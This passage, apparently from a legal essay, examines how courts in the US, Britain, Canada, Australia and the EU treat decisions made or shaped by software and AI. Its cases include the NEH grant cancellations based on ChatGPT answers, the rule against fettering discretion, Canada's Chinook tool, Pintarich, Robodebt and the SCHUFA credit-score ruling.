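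Her reason was a dispute about which court could hear it. Under the Tucker Act, most contract claims seeking money from the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to reverse a decision. The government argued that a cancelled grant is a broken contract and that the whole case belonged in that court. It relied on two emergency orders from 2025 in which the Supreme Court had at least partly sided with it over cancelled grants.

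McMahon found that the plaintiffs' rights came from the Constitution and the NEH statute, and that they wanted her to set the cancellations aside, not to order payment. She reasoned that if the government were right, there might be no court that could hear their constitutional claims. She read the Supreme Court's orders as concerning claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Authors Guild's lawyers had acknowledged that those orders appeared to rule out their own claim under that Act. Winning that claim would gain the plaintiffs nothing more, so McMahon put off deciding it until the Supreme Court settles the question.

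The ruling therefore does not decide whether it is unreasonable to cancel a grant based on a one-line answer from ChatGPT, and it does not forbid the NEH from using AI. McMahon's order still allows the agency to act against particular grants for lawful reasons specific to each one.

### A Chair who uses ChatGPT personally

McMahon also did not need to decide whether McDonald would have abdicated if he had run the prompts himself. That alone would probably not have saved the cancellations, because the constitutional holdings depend on the criteria, whoever applied them, and she read the statute as giving nobody the power to revoke grants wholesale on ideological grounds. A case would test abdication separately only if the Chair had asked ChatGPT a lawful question.

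Under the rule about failed projects, for example, a Chair might have 200 final reports and have to determine which recipients substantially failed to serve the purposes of their grants. The Chair could give ChatGPT each report and ask whether the project did what it promised. Without reading any of the reports, the Chair could then bar every recipient for which ChatGPT answered "No" from using the NEH's name.

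Much of McMahon's reasoning favours this Chair. Congress gave the determination to the Chair, nobody overruled the Chair, and the Chair could have ignored any of the answers. Under the attribution rule, the Chair made the answers their own by adopting them, so it is hard to argue that ChatGPT had taken over the Chair's power. McMahon also found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's rationales, yet she called them the "de facto ultimate decisionmakers". If they decided by adopting the output wholesale, a Chair who did the same would seem to have decided too.

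The barred recipients would quote McMahon's remark about McDonald, that someone who can't explain the choices isn't exercising meaningful authority. This Chair could repeat ChatGPT's sentence about a project but could not defend it to a recipient who said it was wrong. The recipients could also point out that McMahon was asking who had control, so she could name Fox without finding that he had used any judgment. *Morgan* does raise the question of judgment, because it required the official to consider the evidence, although Congress had demanded a full hearing there and did not do so here.

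The recipients probably have the better argument about what the statute requires. If the Chair must determine whether a project failed, it seems that the Chair, or at least staff acting for the Chair, must assess the project in some way. The recipients would have more difficulty finding a legal route. The Supreme Court has warned litigants against presenting ordinary complaints about the misuse of a power as ultra vires claims, and this Chair had the power. The better claim would be that the Chair acted arbitrarily, a kind of claim McMahon left undecided. A court might be more willing to hear it in this example, because a recipient who wants to use the NEH's name again isn't asking for money.

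If ChatGPT answered "No" for 20 of the 200 projects, the Chair could avoid most of the problem by reading those 20 reports before acting. The Chair would then be using ChatGPT to choose which reports to read, and would still be responsible for any failures ChatGPT missed.

### The appeal

The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeal was still pending in late August. On 5 August McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5 percent of the grant money, rather than the 15 percent requested, in case the plaintiffs' lawyers later win fees from it. The scholarly societies have separately appealed her 2025 refusal to hear claims about the wider dismantling of the agency.

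The Second Circuit could reverse on the Tucker Act without addressing AI. McMahon's rule on attribution would then lose its legal force, even though no court had disagreed with it. Even if the rule survives, a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, who would follow it only if they found it persuasive.

Courts are still divided over cancelled grants. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports an August ruling that blocked a freeze by the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies but held that judges could not force them to pay the money out. McMahon's order similarly voids the termination letters without requiring immediate payment. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about grants to University of California researchers that two agencies had tried to cancel over DEI (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's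 bid to cut research grants*). The case appears to be *Thakur v. Trump*, in which the federal appeals court for the western states treated DEI as a viewpoint. McMahon relied on that ruling for the same point. The Supreme Court's refusal sets no precedent, so the Second Circuit is still free to disagree with the ruling.

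## Visa decisions in Britain and Canada and the rule against fettering discretion

The DOGE staff who sorted the humanities grants treated a "Yes" from ChatGPT as enough to cancel a grant, and allowed no exceptions. The English rule against fettering discretion forbids such rigidity, and lawyers have begun to test whether it limits the use of software, which applies one method to everyone. Most of the recent cases concern immigration, where officials have wide discretion and handle very large numbers of applications.

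### British Oxygen and the £25 rule

A 1966 Act allowed the Board of Trade to pay businesses part of the cost of new plant, usually 20 percent, but the Board decided not to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen delivered gas in metal cylinders that cost about £20 each. It spent more than £4 million on them in the three years after the Act took effect, but under the Board's rule it would receive nothing for them.

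In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), Lord Reid upheld the £25 rule in the House of Lords. Parliament had provided that the Board "may" make grants but had given it no guidance on when, so the Board could set its own limits. He saw no great difference between a policy and a rule, and thought a ministry that had dealt with many similar applications would almost certainly have worked out a precise policy. He had no objection to that, provided the ministry was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The Board's officials had considered everything British Oxygen put to them, so they had acted lawfully.

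The rule gives applicants limited protection. Someone with an ordinary case can lose because of a fixed limit, and someone with an unusual case is entitled to have it considered but not to succeed. Lord Reid also thought that an authority should sometimes listen to a substantial argument for changing the policy itself, not only to requests for an exception.

### Decisions dictated by someone else

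An official can also act unlawfully by letting someone else make the decision. The usual English example is *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The housing minister had the power to decide a company's planning appeal over digging for gravel on good farmland. He refused permission because his policy was not to release such land if the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could ask for his colleague's view and give it great weight, but his policy gave a veto to the agriculture minister, who had in effect decided the appeal.

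In *Lavender*, the housing minister had both fettered himself and acted under dictation, because his own rigid policy handed the decision to a colleague. Something similar can happen with software. If a department orders its staff to refuse everyone who scores below 40, it has a fixed rule, and whoever built the scoring system controls how that rule applies. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) rely on *Lavender* to suggest that an official who follows an automated prompt without reflection could be fettering their discretion. At that time, no English court had applied the principle to over-reliance on software.

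### A Windrush application

Britain set up the Windrush Scheme in 2018 after a scandal in which the Home Office had treated long-settled Commonwealth citizens as illegal immigrants. The scheme also covers some of their children. Jeanell Hippolyte's father came to Britain from St Lucia in 1956. She arrived in 2000, aged 17, left when her studies ended, and has lived in Britain continuously since 2020. Seven of her siblings there are British citizens. She met every condition for permanent residence under the scheme except having lived in Britain continuously since she first arrived.

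The Immigration Act 1971 lets the Home Secretary allow people to stay even when they don't qualify under her rules. In the dispute that led to *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), Hippolyte's lawyers asked why the Home Secretary had not used that power. The Home Office replied that it had not thought discretion appropriate "as mandatory requirements have not been met". In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Singh read "as" to mean "because". The Home Secretary had refused to consider an exception because Hippolyte didn't satisfy the rule, but only people who don't satisfy the rule need an exception. She had therefore failed to exercise her discretion at all.

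The Home Secretary also argued that Hippolyte had used the wrong form. Singh answered that a department may have a policy about forms, but the policy can't be rigid either. He gave the example of an authority that accepts requests for discretion only online and ignores a letter from someone without a computer.

A High Court judge had already found the refusal unlawful but had left it in place, because a statute requires English courts to withhold a remedy when it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The Home Office had offered the High Court no evidence of what it would have decided, and Singh thought judges should be especially careful about guessing when an authority has never exercised its discretion. The Home Office had since found internal emails in which an official doubted that an exception would fit the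 "spirit" of the scheme, but they did not change his mind. He quashed the refusal and warned that Hippolyte might lose again after proper consideration.

People could often use Hippolyte's main argument to challenge a score. The High Court judge had described continuous residence as a proxy for strong ties to Britain, and Hippolyte was offering direct evidence of those ties. A score is also a proxy, for example for the likelihood that a visitor will overstay. An applicant with better evidence on that question can ask the official to look at it, and an official who answers that the score is too low makes the same mistake as the Home Office.

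The judgment also explains that the rule against fettering doesn't apply to the Immigration Rules themselves, partly because the Home Secretary must put them before Parliament, which can reject them. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that any requirement an applicant must meet to avoid refusal under those Rules must also be put before Parliament. An applicant could argue that a cut-off score in a visa system is such a requirement. The department would answer that the score only helps an officer apply a requirement Parliament has already seen. That answer would be convincing only if officers actually departed from the score.

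### The eVisa case

Since 2018 the Home Office has been replacing physical immigration documents with eVisas, online records of a person's immigration status. People need proof of their status to work, rent a home or open a bank account. Two claimants, BSC and Suarez, had trouble obtaining this proof for some time, though the Home Office had fixed their problems before the judgment. They argued that regulations from 2008 let the Home Secretary issue either physical or electronic documents, and that she had fettered this discretion by refusing to issue anything but eVisas, even in exceptional cases.

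Mr Justice Eyre rejected the claim on 30 March in the Administrative Court's *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026). His test begins by identifying which power the decision-maker must exercise. Here it was the power to issue a document to someone who applies and meets the conditions. The Home Secretary had to consider each such person, and nobody argued that she had stopped doing so. Separate provisions allowed the document to be physical or electronic, and he treated these as a mechanism for exercising the power. By choosing eVisas for everyone, she had used the power in a way the regulations permitted and had not given it up. The Inner Temple Library's *Fettering Discretion* (2026) lists a commentary that calls this the "non-abdicable power test".

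Eyre accepted that a claimant could still challenge the choice of mechanism as irrational. He found the choice rational because the Home Office had measures to help people when the system failed, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the system also needed a back-up document.

The two rulings are consistent because the Home Office had refused to consider whether Hippolyte could stay, whereas the eVisa policy affected only the form of proof people received for a status they already had. The difference can be small in practice, since someone who can't open an eVisa may lose a job just as someone with no status may. Eyre accepted that the hardship was real, but under his test it can support only a claim of irrationality, which is much harder to prove than fettering.

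Departments will probably use the eVisa ruling to defend AI, by arguing that a model is just a mechanism for exercising a power. That argument works well for software that drafts letters or schedules interviews, but badly for a model that determines who gets a visa, because the official must exercise the power to grant or refuse. The 2008 regulations also expressly allowed electronic documents, whereas few statutes expressly allow a model to decide.

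### Officials, ministers and software

A department might reply that ministers rarely decide visa applications themselves. The *Carltona* principle lets officials act for them, and Cornerstone Barristers' *delegation of functions principles and recent perspectives* describes a presumption that this needs no formal delegation. The department could argue that if an unknown civil servant's act counts as the minister's own, so does the output of a system that civil servants chose, tested and run.

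In 1943, Lord Greene relied both on ministers' lack of time and on the fact that responsible officials did the work. Ministers have no more time now, and they can answer to Parliament for a computer system, but the system is not a responsible official.

Sales (2025) adds to his warning about *Carltona* and software in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers. He thinks the question of legal power may matter little when an official actively decides with AI as an aid, but that it matters when software decides alone or when a person supervises the system without taking part in individual cases. Courts in Australia and Germany have faced the prior question of whether an automated output is a decision in the legal sense.

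Parliament has sometimes legislated to let computers make decisions. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. A claimant could argue from this that Parliament gives express permission when it wants computers to decide. The department could reply that the provision only clarified what was already lawful, but it would then need to explain why Parliament thought it necessary.

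Sinclair's doctoral thesis, *The application of judicial review doctrines to automated administration* (2025), examines *Carltona*, fettering and three other doctrines. Sinclair concludes that some of the five adapt flexibly to automation, while others require things of a decision-maker that the technology may be unable to provide.

### What Chinook does

Canada's immigration department introduced Chinook in 2018 to handle a growing number of applications for temporary visas, study permits and work permits. The Excel-based program takes details such as age and marital status from the department's main case system and displays them in columns. Officers can open the application itself at the same time. The program also supplies prewritten reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt to the applicant.

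Officers can also attach working notes to a file and see "risk indicators" from separate software that searches past applications for patterns linked to fraud and other problems. Staff review these indicators before they appear in Chinook. Every day, the department deletes the material that Chinook generates.

Chinook doesn't make or recommend decisions, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. It is closer to a summary than to a recommendation, although officers may find it easier to refuse when they have a paragraph of refusal reasons ready to paste. *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* (Prehar, 2023) describes another of the department's tools, which sorts applications by complexity. The tool appears to approve the eligibility of simple cases automatically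 and send the rest to officers. Prehar, an immigration lawyer, could not find out how the sorting works. People the tool approves have no reason to sue, which may be why the court cases have been about Chinook.

### How the Federal Court answered

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in Canada. The officer doubted that he would leave when the permit ended, and noted that his plan projected first-year profits of more than $540,000 but gave no evidence of clients. Haghshenas argued that Chinook, which he described as Microsoft AI, had produced the refusal.

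In *Haghshenas v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Brown of Canada's Federal Court found on the evidence that the decision was made by a visa officer "and not by software". He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but thought this made no difference, because a judge asks whether the decision was reasonable, and to ask more would "elevate process over substance". Prehar points out that nobody had explained to Brown how the Chinook software works, and that the government had not answered the claims about it.

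Brown's finding of fact is easy to accept, because the officer's notes discuss the engineer's salary and the lack of warehouse space, as a person who had read the plan could have done. His broader statement is hard to reconcile with the law on fettering. The Federal Court has held in another work permit case that judges should set aside a decision that results from fettered discretion, whatever standard of review they apply. If an officer copied a program's answer without considering the application, the decision would still be flawed even if the answer was sensible.

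Later judges paid more attention to Chinook but asked for proof that it had affected the decision. In the Federal Court's *Raja v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Afzal Raja argued that Chinook let officers process many files too quickly to assess them properly. Justice Ahmed said Raja had given no evidence connecting the program with a flaw in his own case.

Applicants did better when they challenged the reasons for a decision. In *Safarian* (2023), Justice Grammond accepted that officers may use boilerplate, but only if the judge can see that they also considered the facts. He ruled for the applicant, whose refusal contained stock sentences that made no sense given the file. In *Khosravi*, decided about the same time, the officer had also used a stock sentence and ignored the applicant's explanation of her study plan. Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused this,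 but he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

The fullest treatment is the Federal Court's *Mehrara v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian chemical engineer, wanted to take a master's degree in management in Canada and bring her son. Her previous company had stopped operating during the pandemic, and she planned to start another. The officer decided that her ties to Iran would be weaker because her son was travelling with her, and could not see why a self-employed person would want to study.

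Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. They pointed out that the officer had not produced the training manuals and had sworn a statement much like another officer's, and they calculated that there had been too little time to read the file. Justice Battista called this "speculative". The lawyers also asked him to stop presuming, in every case involving Chinook, that officers have considered all the evidence. He refused, because an applicant can usually rebut the presumption by showing that the officer's reasons ignore something important.

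Mehrara won this way because her study plan had explained what the officer claimed not to understand, and the officer had not said why leaving a husband in Iran would give her little reason to return. Battista sent the application to a different officer. He found the court record complete, but said that deleting everything Chinook generates each day "may not reflect best practice" and that the outcome might differ where an officer had seen a risk indicator.

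The Canadian approach lets applicants win without knowing what happened inside the department, and for now it probably helps more of them than a doctrine about software would. But it depends on refusals that show the officer did not think about the case, as Chinook's stock sentences did. A language model could write an individual refusal for each applicant, mentioning the chemical engineering degree and the closed company, and a judge would find it much harder to tell whether an officer had considered either.

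### Whether a trained model is a rigid policy

A model trained on past decisions learns which kinds of application officials granted and refused, and treats new applications the same way. Sales, following Jennifer Cobbe's *Administrative Law and the Machines of Government* (2019), observes that such systems apply a single statistical model to everyone. This makes them consistent, but they may miss what is particular about a case. Courts may therefore find them unsuitable where officials need to use discretion case by case or make exceptions to a policy.

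Sales also makes the opposite argument in his lecture. He thinks AI could make administration more responsive, so that the state treats people according to their own circumstances and not as members of a category. The £25 limit and the refusal of Hippolyte's application each depended on a single fact. A model can use hundreds, so two applicants who look identical under a written rule may get different scores.

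Suppose a council has a fund from which it "may" help residents in financial difficulty, and it normally refuses anyone with savings above £6,000. One applicant has £7,000, which she is saving for her daughter's wheelchair. The written rule excludes her, but an officer who reads her letter can make an exception. A scoring model trained on 20,000 past applications might give her a better result because it also takes account of her high rent. But if the form has no field for the wheelchair, the wheelchair can't affect her score. A language model that reads her letter could take it into account even if nobody had planned for it.

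The language model would come closer to what Lord Reid required than the scoring model or the strictly applied written rule. But if someone the model refused could not reach an official, it would still be hard to say that the council had listened. Lord Reid also spoke of listening to arguments for changing a policy. If the applicant argues that £6,000 is too low for anyone with a disabled child, she is asking for a new policy, and a model trained on the old decisions is likely to repeat the old one. Somebody at the council has to be able to hear that argument and act on it.

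Another advantage of a written rule is that people can read it. British Oxygen knew about the £25 limit and could argue against it. An applicant who doesn't know what lowered her score can't explain why her case is different.

Sales doubts that AI is yet suited to evaluative questions, such as whether someone is of good character or a danger to the community. Models have improved quickly, and today's can write a careful assessment of a person from a long file, so the objection that AI lacks the ability to decide is becoming weaker than the objection that it lacks the authority. Sales also suggests that the rule against fettering may limit AI to helping officials, for example by raising "red flags" for a person to examine.

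Sorting applications can also influence decisions. Sales mentions a Home Office tool that graded visa applications by risk and had a significant effect on the outcomes. After campaigners challenged it, the Home Office agreed in 2020 to stop using it, so no court ruled on whether it fettered officers' discretion.

Officials also have reasons to follow a system closely. English courts increasingly value consistency, and a person sometimes has a right to have an authority apply its stated policy to their case. If a model applies that policy accurately, an officer who often overrides the model may treat similar people differently. But the courts do not allow an authority to pursue consistency "at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

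### What a claimant would have to prove

Fettering is easiest to prove when the authority admits it, and Hippolyte won because the Home Office had put its reasoning in a letter. Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, advises public bodies not to suggest in correspondence that a discretion "does not apply", and warns them against letting automation displace it. Careful authorities will write better letters, but only some of them will also exercise their discretion.

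Without an admission, the claimant can look for something the decision should have addressed but didn't. Kazim and Tomlinson consider this the simpler kind of case because the claimant doesn't have to show why the official missed the point. In the harder kind, the claimant must prove that officials had come to rely too much on the system. Experiments have found this automation bias in some settings but not in others, so a court can't assume it. Kazim and Tomlinson think the bias would most likely show up in data on how often officials depart from a system's prompts. The government would have to collect that data in enough detail and make it available, and often it doesn't.

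Even good data may prove little if it only measures how often officers agree with the model. Suppose the council's model recommends refusing 600 applicants and the officers refuse all 600. *British Oxygen* allows the council to answer that the officers followed a sound policy and that no case justified an exception. The claimant should look for applicants who offered something new. If 40 of the 600 had sent letters about unusual circumstances, and the records show that no officer opened any of them, the council was not willing to listen. If officers had opened and answered all 40, the claim would probably fail, even with 100 percent agreement. A large number of refusals is not enough either. In January 2026, Yazdani reported in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* that the Canadian court had rejected a claim of "mass refusal" of entrepreneurs'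 work permits.

English procedure makes these records hard to get. In judicial review, judges usually rely on the authority's duty to explain fully how it made the decision (the duty of candour), rather than ordering it to hand over documents or letting lawyers question witnesses. Sales expects that claimants will need design documents, training manuals and expert evidence about how a system works, and that judges may have to let lawyers cross-examine experts. Claimants normally have at most three months to start a case. Alshehri (2026), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice*, adds that the bodies reviewing automated decisions often lack the expertise to assess them.

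A claimant who proves fettering may still face the argument that defeated Hippolyte in the High Court, that the result would have been the same anyway. An authority with a model could try to support this by rerunning the application with the wheelchair included and showing the judge another refusal, but that would only be evidence of what the model would recommend. Under *Hippolyte*, the court would want evidence of how an official would have used the discretion, and the authority would have to get that from a witness.

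## When a machine's output counts as the decision: an Australian tax letter and a German credit score

The visa applicants in the British and Canadian cases were challenging decisions, and their lawyers argued about how an official had reached them. When a computer writes the letter, a court may first have to ask whether anyone has decided anything. An Australian court faced that question in 2018 over interest on a tax debt, and found that no decision existed because of an officer's inattention. The European Union's highest court faced a version of it in 2023 over a credit score. It held that the score was itself a decision because lenders relied heavily on it.

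### A letter that nobody read

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, arose from four years of late tax returns. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. The Commissioner of Taxation has discretion to waive such interest, for example where special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. Pintarich's accountant asked for a full waiver, blaming the delay on a long divorce case. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart authorised to decide in a deputy commissioner's name.

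Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank. But Celantano wrote in a note of the call that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The letter sent on 8 December said that a lump sum of $839,115.43 would be accepted if paid by 30 January, and that this "payout figure" included estimated interest. Celantano had not read it and could not explain afterwards how the sentence about interest got in. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on the due date.

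The tax office continued to treat Pintarich's request as undecided. In May 2015 it refused to waive most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90. A year later it agreed to a partial waiver, admitting that it had wrongly told him the lump sum would satisfy the debt. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 to waive the interest and could not use it again, so the 2016 decision was ultra vires.

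### A conclusion and an outward act

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But he lost because they held that a decision requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The letter was an outward act, though Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay. Celantano had not made up his mind about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000. Nobody else at the office had considered the question either.

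The majority took this test from a 1999 refugee case about when a tribunal's ruling became final. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the matter. The majority acknowledged this difference and accepted that the test might not suit every issue. A court in Western Australia had found that a council refused one polo tournament simply by permitting a rival one on the same beach on the same day, even if nobody had considered refusing the first.

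Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He accepted that officials usually think before they decide, but wrote that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was before him, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr thought there would equally have been a decision if Celantano had dictated a correct letter, received a wrong one from the typist and signed it unread. A court's order also counts as a decision when it fails to express what the judge intended, until somebody corrects it.

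Kerr found it artificial that the office stood by the letter's payment deadline but disowned the part about interest. Under his approach, agencies could still have corrected some computer errors, because an agency can sometimes treat a seriously flawed decision as void and decide again. The deputy commissioner had chosen not to argue that.

As in *R v Adams*, the court refused to treat a document as an exercise of a power because the right person had not considered the matter. Without that rule, a stray sentence in a template could give away $335,000 of public money. But Gerry Adams used the rule against the government that had detained him, whereas the tax office used it to avoid being bound by its own letter. An agency that has built a system, chosen its templates and let staff send letters unread seems to have a weak claim to that protection.

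### Nothing to enforce

The ruling left Pintarich with a written promise but no decision behind it. At the hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to rely on contract, or on estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. He did, but they refused permission because he had not raised either argument at trial, when the tax office could have answered with evidence. Kerr agreed with the refusal, though he saw potential merit in both arguments. He also pointed out that the bank had relied on the letter when it lent money. In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, declined to hear a further appeal.

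The majority acknowledged that the result might look unfair and that people might be less able to rely on official letters. They thought the situation was unlikely to arise often, partly because an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect its officer's conclusion. But the agency is the party that has this evidence. Under *Morgan*, an American official would seldom have to testify about whether a letter reflected their conclusion, but Celantano did so freely, and his testimony helped his employer avoid being bound by the letter.

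In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) thinks the majority underestimated how common such letters would become, and regrets that the High Court did not take the chance to reconsider what a decision is. Huggins also reports that a senator asked the tax commissioners whether people could still trust the agency's letters. One commissioner conceded that the letter did not look good for the agency and promised steps to make automated letters reliable.

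The majority's rule could occasionally help a citizen. Someone who receives an automated demand for money could argue that it has no legal force because no official reached a conclusion about the debt. If a program refuses someone's claim, they could argue that the claim is still undecided and ask a court to order a decision. But an agency can respond by having an official look at the file and reach the same result. A person with a favourable letter may already have borrowed money or signed a lease because of it, and a new decision can't undo that.

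### Statutes that adopt the computer's output

A legislature can avoid the problem by declaring that what the computer produces is the official's decision. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act has done this since 2001. Section 6A lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own, so nobody has to look for a mental process. Huggins cites a journalist's count of 29 such provisions in July 2017. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) identifies 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. Only some of them add safeguards.

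A provision like section 6A might not have helped Pintarich. It covers a program that the agency has set up to make a decision, and the tax office used its template only to produce letters. A court would still have had to determine whether the office had arranged for the software to decide about interest or only to report an officer's decision.

These provisions settle who made a decision but leave open whether it was lawful. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that administrative law applies whether a person or a program decides, and warns of what amounts to fettering when agencies automate discretionary decisions. Most of the systems in use calculate a payment from a formula, so little is lost when no official considers the calculation. The law is less clear when a statute broadly allows a program to make "decisions" and some of them involve discretion. An applicant would argue that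 Parliament in 2001 had simple calculating programs in mind. The agency would rely on the plain words of the statute, and its case gets stronger as models become able to read and respond to an applicant's letter.

### Robodebt and the reform that followed

The Robodebt scheme showed that legal authority to automate a decision does not make up for a faulty method. From 2015 Australia's welfare agency took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Where the averaged figure was higher, the agency claimed that it had overpaid them. The method produced false debts for people with irregular work, such as a student who earned most of a year's income over the summer. In 2019, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker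 that she owed the money. Section 6A had allowed decisions by computer throughout, but it did not remove the need for evidence.

A Royal Commission found the scheme unlawful in July 2023. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and published algorithms that independent experts could check. It also recommended a body to audit automated systems.

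Parliament has not yet enacted that framework. The government consulted on one in late 2024, received more than 40 submissions, and in 2026 tasked the Attorney-General with developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced an alternative bill on 7 September. It would require human oversight, with power to override, for high-risk decisions across the federal government, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), adds that it would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill. A smaller change starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations must begin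 to disclose in their privacy policies how they use automated decisions.

Agencies have kept making the kind of mistake the Royal Commission warned about. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes unlawful cancellations by a system that nobody had updated after the law changed.

### An algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Australia's system for assessing older people's care needs has the opposite problem to Pintarich's letter. An assessor enters answers into a digital application, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and algorithms then set the person's funding level and, for care at home, their priority. Under current law the assessor can't substitute a different result, even one they think is clinically right. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's transcript, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the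 host asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether a human could override the algorithm. Rae answered that a person carries out the assessment and another can review the decision afterwards, and argued that the rules must apply to everybody equally.

Fairness between applicants is a serious argument for a binding formula when money is limited, and letting assessors depart from the formula could favour people who argue well. But the argument assumes that the formula measures need correctly. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

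The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department cited 22,000 live trials from 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that these had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The investigation did not test how often the algorithm was wrong. The Senate has voted to let assessors overrule the algorithm, while the government plans a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

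A member of the government's advisory panel has compared the tool with Robodebt. However, the Robodebt debts had no lawful basis, whereas legislation supports the aged care results. Assessors who follow the algorithm aren't abdicating their discretion, since the law gives them no power to depart from it. An older person could still argue that a particular result breached the statute, but not that the assessor had failed to exercise discretion.

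### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) notes that the EU Court reads the right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

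The word "solely" seemed to exempt lenders who use a score but leave the final choice to an employee. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores. A lender refused a loan to the claimant, OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ sued the state.

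The Court held that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly. It also reasoned that if only the lender's choice counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

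A US court applying *Consumers' Research* would start from the opposite view, that SCHUFA's score is not itself the decision, because the score has no effect until somebody else acts on it. The same was true of the figures from the FCC's private adviser. But the Supreme Court was asking whether a private company held public power, while the EU Court was asking whether the person affected could find out what had happened and object.

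The judgment did not ban credit scoring. The case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorised it under one of the exceptions. In February 2025, the EU Court ruled in a case involving the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It also held that a scoring company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests.

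### How much reliance is strong

The Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's account that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog 2023), but gave no percentage. Whether a score is a decision therefore depends on how the lender acts on it.

The relevant fact is how often the lender refuses people with low scores, which can differ greatly from how often it follows the score overall. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank and 100 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 97 of the 100, and it also refuses 400 of the 900 with good scores because of their income or their jobs. The bank probably draws strongly on the score, because it refused almost everyone with a low one, even though going against the score in 403 of the 1,000 cases looks like independent judgement.

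The bank could argue that the 97 applicants it refused were poor risks anyway. People with low scores often have low incomes too, and an employee who never saw the scores might have refused most of them. The Court did not discuss this because the national court had already found that the score mattered. In a disputed case, a judge would want to compare applicants with similar incomes and different scores, or to know what the bank told its staff to do. An instruction to decline everyone below a certain score would show that the score was decisive, without any need for statistics.

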